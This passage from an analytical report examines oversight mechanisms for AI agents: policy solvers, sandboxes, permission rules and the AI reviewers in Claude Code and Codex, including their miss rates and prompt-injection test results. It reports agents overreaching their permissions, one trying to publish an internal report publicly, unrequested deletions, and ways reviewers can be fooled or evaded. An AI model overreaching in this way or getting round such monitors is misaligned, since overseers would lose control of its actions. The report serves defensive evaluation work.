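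Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to compare the model's proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows only tool calls that the current policy already allows, the software accepts it automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When the initial rules were frozen, 2.5% of attacks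 on AgentDojo succeeded. None succeeded when the rules were reviewed by hand, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would never grant unrestricted use of a money-transfer tool.

Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would have had few to review, but they would still need to understand each one. In the Northwind case, the model might propose a rule allowing payment to Northwind Ltd's account, and the employee would see much the same misleading screen as under human approval.

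### Sandboxes, budgets and circuit breakers

Rules about tool calls work only when the tools have clear names and inputs. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can do thousands of things through a single "run code" tool, but a sandbox limits what those programs can reach.

Podala Narasimha points out that ordinary containers, the usual way of separating programs on a server, share the core of the operating system. One flaw in that core could let malicious code escape its container. Two stronger options are gVisor, which puts a substitute core between the program and the real one, and Kata Containers, which gives each group of programs its own small virtual machine. The sandbox in his design contains no credentials, has no outside network access by default and lasts for only one session. In a finance department, an agent could use such a sandbox to run a script that matches invoices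 to bank records. The script might give wrong totals, but it could not connect to the bank.

Podala Narasimha proposes budgets that cap tool calls, changes within a given period, the amount of text a model processes, and spending. These budgets limit the total loss but don't identify which payment is wrong. If the accounts-payable agent may spend $100,000 a day, for example, the Northwind payment is well within the limit.

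A circuit breaker stops the agent when its actions aren't working. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent keeps restarting an application that is failing because of a fault in a separate database, and each restart makes the outage worse. The breaker trips when repairs to the same application repeatedly fail, when the rules repeatedly block the agent's actions, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. The agent then has to hand the incident to a person. He considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker. That seems plausible, but his paper contains no incident counts to support it.

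He also recommends enforcing important limits in two places. For instance, the gateway and the Kubernetes server each have a rule that forbids an agent to reduce a running application to zero copies. The server's rule applies even if someone steals the agent's credentials and bypasses the gateway. This leaves more rules to keep consistent, and he lists drift between them among the remaining risks.

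### The difficulty of writing good limits

All these mechanisms enforce whatever rules they are given, so someone has to write good ones. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this is harder for agents than for ordinary software. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access it needs. A developer can apply this principle to a payroll program because the program does a known set of things. An agent might do almost anything, and often the only person who can set its limits is the user who typed the request, who may know nothing about security.

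Even simple rules can contain mistakes. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an example requirement says refunds should be "$500 or less", but the rule beneath it permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. This mistake only blocks a valid refund, but a similar one in a "forbid" rule could allow a payment that the company meant to stop.

AWS lets an administrator describe a rule in plain English, which a model translates into Cedar. Software then checks that the rule refers to real tools and inputs. According to AWS, a further step turns each rule into a mathematical formula and looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. These checks catch bad mistakes, but the $500 rule would pass them because it is valid and allows some requests but not others. Only someone who knows the refund policy would notice the problem.

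One of Sohail and Haider's own contracts lacked default values for some contact details, which caused five validation failures in a row until they corrected it. They call contract design the critical investment and say that a contract with weak validation brings back the risks that BAL is meant to prevent.

People also write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a language interpreter such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two shares are of all users or only of those who had written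 a rule, so the proportion of all users with a rule that allowed nearly anything could be almost half or about a quarter.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making an AI supervisor the default, so it had a reason to show permission rules at their worst. But it also acted on the finding by making Claude Code ignore very broad rules while the supervisor is active and keep applying narrower ones.

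The figures come from developers who wrote rules for their own convenience, often to stop repeated prompts. A finance manager who sets limits for a whole department has different motives and an easier job, because an action such as "Pay supplier invoice" has only three or four inputs, each with an obvious range. A command line can run any program, so in a finance department the Python rule would be closest to giving an agent full use of the bank's website.

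Researchers have proposed many ways to make rule-writing easier. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems that let individual users set permissions for their agents. Twelve reduced the effort required of users, eleven had rules with a precise formal meaning and twelve enforced rules without relying on an AI's judgement, but none did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and none came with a proof that its enforcement code worked correctly.

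The survey places Progent among systems whose users write structured rules themselves. The version of Progent that drafts its own rules seems closer to having all three qualities, although someone must still decide how to handle expansions.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Most of these products either asked the user repeatedly or left the decision to an AI reviewer that the user could barely control. In Claude, they set creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but the agent created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to revoke an old session's access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser.

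These are products for individuals, and the survey excluded systems that apply one policy to every user, so it is weak evidence about a company whose administrators write rules for a payment system. Such a company's software already records who may approve payments and up to what amount. BAL reuses those records, so nobody has to write them again. The objection that limits are hard to write is strongest for a general assistant that has many tools and takes on new tasks every day, and much weaker for an agent that does a few well-defined things in an application that already has good rules.

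### Permitted actions on the wrong record

Better rules would not have prevented either of the wrong-record changes in Sohail and Haider's trial. Suppose the user wants to change John Smith's phone number and the agent changes John Doe's. The change passes every check because the user is allowed to edit clients, John Doe is a client in the right workspace, and the new phone number has the right number of digits. The change is wrong only because the user meant John Smith, and the request the agent sends to the system has no field for which client the user meant.

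A rule can catch such an error when another record contains the missing fact. The Northwind invoice, for example, includes the sender's bank account, but the client file doesn't show which John the user meant.

Others who build permission limits also accept that these can't ensure a permitted action is the right one. Fatmi doesn't have Faramesh check whether the user's intent is correct, because that would make its decisions less predictable. Podala Narasimha writes that a policy can forbid inputs known to be bad but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. Shi and colleagues left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests of Progent because the attacks steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, and Progent has no basis for choosing between them.

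BAL is designed to ask the user when a request is ambiguous. Its contract for updating clients accepts either a client's identification number or a search term. If the agent sends "John" and the search finds three clients, BAL returns all three with details that tell them apart, and changes nothing until the user has chosen one. In the trial, the system asked for clarification in three of the four ambiguous cases, compared with one of four when the layers were off. Sohail and Haider found that clashing names are routine in business data, though they had thought of this as a feature for rare cases.

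The step works only if the agent passes the ambiguity on to it. In the Northwind case, the agent has already picked one of the two names. If it sends Northwind Ltd's supplier number, the payment contract finds exactly one match, and the employee isn't asked. To prevent this, the company could have the supplier search send any search with two results to the employee before the agent can use either. Or it could accept only invoice numbers for payments, as in the stricter contract. Neither change helps if the file is incomplete. If someone had entered Northwind Logistics under its parent company's name, the search would return only Northwind Ltd, and the agent would proceed without the employee being asked.

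Clarification also interrupts people. Eight of the 25 tasks in the trial needed someone to answer a question or confirm a plan, although Sohail and Haider deliberately chose a high share of difficult cases. But an employee who has to choose between "Northwind Ltd, no open invoices" and "Northwind Logistics, $48,000 due" can't just press "approve" out of habit, as they might with an approval request.

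## The case for an AI supervisor

One morning an employee tells the accounts-payable agent not to pay Northwind Ltd until the two companies settle a dispute over a delivery. That afternoon the agent prepares a $6,000 payment to Northwind. The amount is below the $10,000 cap, the supplier is on the approved list and the bank account matches the invoice, so the payment passes every rule. A second model that reads both the employee's message and the proposed payment has enough information to stop it.

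The strongest argument for an AI supervisor is that it can check an action against what the user meant. It can compare a tool call with the conversation, however the user phrased the request, and it doesn't get tired.

Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The AI supervisor stopped it because the role went far beyond the request. A rule could forbid agents to grant that role, but it would also get in the way of an administrator who wanted to grant it. Anthropic chose this incident to promote its product, so the incident doesn't show how often a supervisor catches such overreach.

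There is also an argument for having a separate model review the agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) points out that developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A separate reviewer has no task to finish and only decides whether an action should run. Its developers can test and improve that decision separately.

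### Auto mode in Claude Code

In auto mode, Claude Code sends risky actions to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, instead of asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on health information, still start with human approval.

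Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code works through a fixed order, and the first match decides:

| Proposed action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Matches a rule that denies it | Claude Code blocks it |
| Matches a narrow rule that allows it, such as one for a single test command | It runs |
| Matches a rule that requires a prompt | A person decides |
| Reads a file, or edits one in the project folder | It runs, with a few exceptions such as protected files |
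| Anything else, such as most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools | The classifier reviews it |

Anthropic lets the agent edit project files without review because the user can inspect those edits afterwards through version control. A company can also require a person, instead of the classifier, to approve the use of a particular tool. A finance department could have a clerk approve payments while the classifier reviews the agent's other work.

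The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model reads the policy and the transcript, then answers yes to block the action or no to let it run. The answer is a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. Its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it answers yes, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

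The model checks the action against a list of things to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. The first list includes deploying to production, granting permissions, deleting cloud storage in bulk and merging a code change that no person has approved. Anthropic's engineers set a high bar for authorisation, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question and not as permission. The model also has to judge an action by what it does. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model evaluates the contents of the script.

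The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. The engineers remove the prose so that the agent can't argue for its own actions, for example by writing that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier. They remove tool results because attackers can hide instructions there. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads it, but can still detect that the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent anywhere.

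The engineers also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on their overreach cases when they added the agent's prose and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Hiding the tool results in the original Northwind case would keep the classifier from detecting that the search returned two suppliers. It might well block the $48,000 payment anyway, because the engineers want it to block actions whose target the agent inferred, as in the "cancel my job" incident. But it could block a correct payment to Northwind Logistics for the same reason, since the employee didn't name that firm either.

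Anthropic now also gives the classifier the project's instruction file and, before a command that could discard work, a report on which files have changes not yet saved in version control. A company's own software can attach notes to a tool result for the classifier to read. After the supplier search, for example, the software could note that two suppliers matched, without showing the classifier the text of an invoice.

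A separate filter scans tool results for signs of prompt injection before the agent reads them. If it finds any, it warns the agent to treat the content with suspicion but does not block it.

### From a refusal to a person

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal instead of the tool's result, with an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the block. In most sessions the refusal identifies only the rule the agent broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". The agent may then try another method or ask the user. One agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next.

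When an action is blocked, the user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list, after which the agent may try it again. The user can also approve it in conversation, but the approval has to be specific. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a code repository's history, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user types. To send company secrets to an outside destination, for instance, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

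After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Approving the action turns auto mode on again. In an overnight run with nobody to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working. Auto mode originally ended such runs. The change seems sensible for a batch of 60 payments, because one disputed invoice shouldn't hold up the other 59, but somebody has to check in the morning which payments didn't go out. If the reviewing server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

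The employee's instruction not to pay Northwind Ltd would work in a similar way. Auto mode treats a limit such as "don't push" as a reason to block until the user lifts it. The agent can't lift it by deciding the dispute is over. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, and the limit may be lost if Claude Code condenses the transcript during a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always hold.

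### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox where, by default, it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. Auto-review doesn't review actions within those limits. When the agent needs to go beyond them, it asks for approval, and a separate Codex agent decides in place of a person.

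OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists the requests that trigger a review, including commands that need wider access, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and calls to outside tools whose settings require approval. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it reviews only requests that would otherwise go to the user.

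This reviewer gets more evidence than Anthropic's classifier. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the Northwind case, if the company had set the payment tool to require approval, the reviewer could find both suppliers in the search results and look up the invoice. It would also read any instructions an attacker had hidden in that invoice.

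Whether a reviewer should read tool results probably depends on the work. In coding, the danger is often clear from the command itself, so a reviewer loses little by not reading them. But a payment to the wrong supplier looks just like a payment to the right one, and a reviewer can't tell them apart without the invoice or the supplier search.

After a denial, the main agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction to find a much safer alternative or to stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent finds an acceptable solution in more than half of these cases within OpenAI. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve the exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through Auto-review, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

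In April the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models judged both risk and intent better. OpenAI later made Auto-review mandatory for its internal use of Codex and revised it in October 2026 to block attempts to disable safety monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). OpenAI also uses it as one of several controls on persistent agents, which run for long periods.

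### The companies' own error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published test results. OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denied. For example, recall was 90.3% for synthetic cases of overreach. The table shows OpenAI's results as miss rates (100% minus recall).

| Test | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% |
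| Auto mode: real overreach missed | 52 | 17% |
| Auto mode: synthetic attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto-review: synthetic overreach missed | Not given | 9.7% |
| Auto-review: synthetic prompt injections missed | Not given | 0.7% |
| Auto-review: user-approved requests denied | Not given | 0.9% |

The 17% miss rate deserves the most attention because it comes from actions that Claude Code really tried to take. Anthropic calls it "the honest number". It is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, even if the cases were a random sample. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, and the current default, Claude Sonnet 5, may do better.

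In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the repository's history. The engineers tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good. A finance department can expect the same weakness. An employee who writes "get the Northwind account cleared today" has asked for the account to be cleared, but hasn't agreed to send $48,000 to whichever Northwind the agent picks.

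Auto-review's 0.7% miss rate covers injections that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues add destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rises to 9.8%, though they consider most of those misses too minor to need blocking. On a separate benchmark, the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the dangerous sessions. This standard is lenient because the rejection might come after the damage.

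The 0.9% is the share of requests that people at OpenAI had approved and the reviewer denied. Trębacz and colleagues use it to measure how much the feature gets in the way, but it is hard to interpret. People also approve requests without understanding them, so some of the denials may have been right.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has also tested auto mode, spending two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

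Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure covers both the unseen attacks and those Apollo had shared, which Anthropic had already worked on. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

At these error rates, the classifier's usefulness depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier catches about eight of the 10. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so roughly five in six of its blocks are mistakes.

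The same calculation with other assumptions gives very different results:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

A safer agent makes its supervisor look worse, because nearly all the actions the supervisor could block are harmless. The supervisor may still be worth having if one action in 10,000 would delete a customer database.

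The calculation also shows why Anthropic uses two stages. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the real overreach cases. In the 10-in-10,000 example, it would catch about nine dangerous actions and raise 849 false alarms. The second stage removes about 809 of those false alarms but lets roughly one more dangerous action through. For most coding, the reduction in false alarms is worth the added risk. For payments, a company might prefer to accept more false alarms and catch more dangerous actions, depending on the sums involved.

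The number of blocked actions doesn't show whether the blocks were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier works. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

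A false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry, because the agent can look for another way to do the job. An accounts-payable agent often has no other way to pay a legitimate invoice, so the payment would have to go to a clerk. Forty-eight referrals in 10,000 actions is manageable, but a clerk who finds that five in six are harmless may start approving them all.

### Injection tests that Anthropic commissioned

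Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well Claude Code and Codex resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause serious harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Forty-two of the 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

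Zero successful attacks in 720 runs is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks. With permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The ten runs of each scenario are also not independent. If repeated runs tend to end the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 72 than to 720, and zero successes in 72 runs would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

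The Codex figures are more useful for judging AI supervision, although Anthropic published them to show a competitor's weakness. With full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, over three times the rate with Auto-review. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the difference doesn't measure the reviewer's effect alone.

The attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so they were new to all the tested models. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, after the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results.

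### What happens when the reviewer is wrong

An AI supervisor offers no guarantee, and both companies tell their users so. OpenAI's testers have misled Auto-review into approving actions it should have referred to the user. A model might also block a payment today and allow the same one tomorrow because an employee phrased the request differently, which would not happen with a fixed cap.

Defenders of AI supervisors reply that these can work alongside fixed limits. Deny rules still apply in auto mode, and Codex stays in its sandbox under Auto-review. Defenders also compare supervisors with having no checks, since people often turn checks off when approval becomes a nuisance. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. The reports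 show that files can be lost when both are off, but they can't show which of the two would have prevented the deletions.

Anthropic's engineers describe auto mode's 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement over no checks but arguably a step backwards from careful human approval. They don't recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure, a category that surely includes a payment system.

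### Mistakes that both models make

The agent and its reviewer usually come from the same developer. By default, Claude Sonnet 5 reviews the actions of other Claude models, and when that model is unavailable, the reviewer can be the same model as the agent. Two models with similar training may miss the same errors. If the agent interprets "Northwind" as Northwind Ltd, its reviewer may interpret it the same way.

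One reply is that the two models do different jobs with different information. Anthropic's classifier doesn't read the agent's account of why Northwind Ltd is the right payee, so the agent can't pass its mistake on that way. But the classifier could still make the same mistake independently.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate already includes some of this effect, because a Claude model was judging real mistakes made by other Claude models. Synthetic tests are less informative here because the dangerous actions in them may not be mistakes the agent would make. A direct test would have models from several developers review the same real mistakes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports such a test for these products. Claude Code users can now choose a different model as the classifier, but the example in Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is only an older version of the default.

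### Actions that no reviewer reads

Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and auto mode skips most edits to project files. An agent can do a lot of harm within those limits. Suppose a finance department lets its agent edit the supplier file freely and sends only payments for review. The agent mixes up two suppliers called Northwind and overwrites one's bank details with the other's. Nobody reviews the edit, so the next payment to that supplier has the right name on it but goes to the wrong account.

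The usual answer is to draw the boundary so that the agent can do only easily reversible things without review. If a supplier file has no version history, for example, a change to the bank details in it should require review. OpenAI also advises companies to loosen the boundary when harmless actions keep triggering reviews, by permitting those specific actions in the sandbox rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them.

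A reviewed action can contain steps that the reviewer doesn't check individually. In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the agent writes code that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the code once, before it runs, but doesn't review each call the code makes. In a finance department, a single review could therefore cover a program that pays 60 invoices.

Auto-review also does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues note that such a model could make a request that looks harmless or stay within the sandbox. They recommend also monitoring the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Anthropic's engineers see the two checks as complementary. Their classifier can block a harmful action even when the agent's reasoning conceals the motive, while a monitor that reads the reasoning may catch a bad motive behind an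 action that looks harmless.

### Supervisors outside coding

Companies are extending AI supervisors beyond coding faster than they are publishing evidence of how well the supervisors work there. In late October 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, but it notes that its published data cover only Claude Code. OpenAI's auto-review can check calls to business applications, but the results from Trębacz and colleagues are for Codex. Neither company's figures include a miss rate for supplier payments, refunds or changes to customer records.

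Other vendors sell supervisors for such work, and the research firm Gartner calls AI that monitors other agents "guardian agents". Sierra's customer-service supervisors review an agent's replies as well as its actions. Reviewing replies differs from reviewing commands because an agent can do harm without making a tool call, for example by wrongly promising a customer a refund. A supervisor needs the company's refund policy to catch that mistake, so a test on shell commands wouldn't show whether it can.

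Payments are harder to review than code in that the reviewer needs facts from outside the tool call, such as whose name is on the invoice. But they are easier in that there are only a few such facts, and ordinary software can supply them, for example through a dry run like the one Pan and Hou give their AI reviewer.

A finance department could run its own test of a supervisor before relying on it. It could mix payments that went wrong in past years with ordinary ones and have the supervisor judge them all, without the power to block any. Finding enough errors would be difficult. If the supervisor caught all of 52 past mistakes, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1%, the department would need the supervisor to catch about 300 mistakes without a miss.

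## How well people, rules and AI reviewers stop unwanted actions

Two experiments from August 2026 seem to disagree about whether people or AI reviewers are better at stopping unwanted actions. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, the company's AI reviewer stopped 89% of dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested versions of human approval, user-written rules and AI review on people who don't work in software. Those who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. They did slightly better than people with an AI reviewer and much better than people who wrote their own rules.

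Much of the contradiction comes from differences in how the experiments were set up. Anthropic's AI reviewer made the final decision, while Yan's could only pass an action to a person, who often approved it. The people in the two experiments also saw very different requests. Neither experiment took place in a business system, so a finance department has to work out which participants its own clerks resemble.

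### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

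The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed about the same.

The artificial setting could raise or lower the figure for human reviewers. Testers with no project to lose have little reason to read a command closely, and may assume that nothing in a test environment can do damage. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

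The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless testers may make up more of the late group.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode or the testers in this study. Auto mode blocks few harmless actions in Anthropic's other tests, so excessive blocking probably explains little of its lead, but there is no similar evidence on how often the testers block harmless actions.

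The study supports a product that Anthropic sells, and Anthropic's account doesn't list the commands or say who judged them dangerous. If they resembled the examples in the classifier's own block rules, auto mode had an easier test than the people. Its true lead may therefore be smaller than 75 points, but these problems probably don't explain all of it. Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

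### What a person adds to the AI reviewer

A company might hope to get the best of both by having a person check whatever the AI reviewer allows. Anthropic's figures give some idea of what that would achieve. It reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
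|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those, or about 5%, which raised the total stopped to 943, or 89.6%.

Testers refused nearly 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. Testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, presumably because some looked harmless to almost any reviewer. The gap between six and 16 is larger than chance would usually produce, provided the testers didn't all see the same handful of commands.

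Adding the AI reviewer to a person's check helps far more. Auto mode blocked 88% of the commands that testers approved.

The calculation applies to people who see every prompt in a long session. A clerk who reviews ten large payments a day, with the invoices open, might catch much more than 5% of what an AI reviewer lets through. Anthropic didn't test that arrangement. It advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, which makes sense only if careful reviewers do much better than its testers did.

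### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two designs in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

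The agent did harm of at least that severity without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Someone who works on a live database may keep manual approval because the work is risky, and that work would then produce more harm under any check. Some harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that nobody reviewed because the user's own rules let the commands run without a prompt.

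The comparison also depends on how Anthropic selected the sessions. Anthropic doesn't say what share of each kind its safety system flags, but suppose it flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, because long unattended runs trigger it more often. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then contain serious unrequested harm, making auto mode look slightly worse. But if auto mode sessions contain more actions, a comparison per action would favour auto mode more than these figures do.

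### Approval rates and habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported when it first described auto mode. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all prompts. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that users are careless unless it's also known how many prompts they should have refused.

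The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they still read what they are asked to approve when they are able to judge it. The figure doesn't measure how often they notice danger, because people often reject a plan to ask for a different design.

Many people also turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt told the user too little to make an informed choice. A few reports involved both problems.

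Following the same people over time gives better evidence of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes from AI agents in public software projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code fell from about 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

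Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone. Yu, Jia and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals of the agents' code rose. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if that code had improved, and the researchers can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of its quality.

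### Attentive people who miss the error

People also let mistakes through for reasons other than habit. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that passing those checks didn't prove the code correct.

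Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five.

They hadn't just accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, and the researchers traced where it fell short:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
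| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in other ways. The largest loss came from people who ran the example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own work, without considering what might be wrong.

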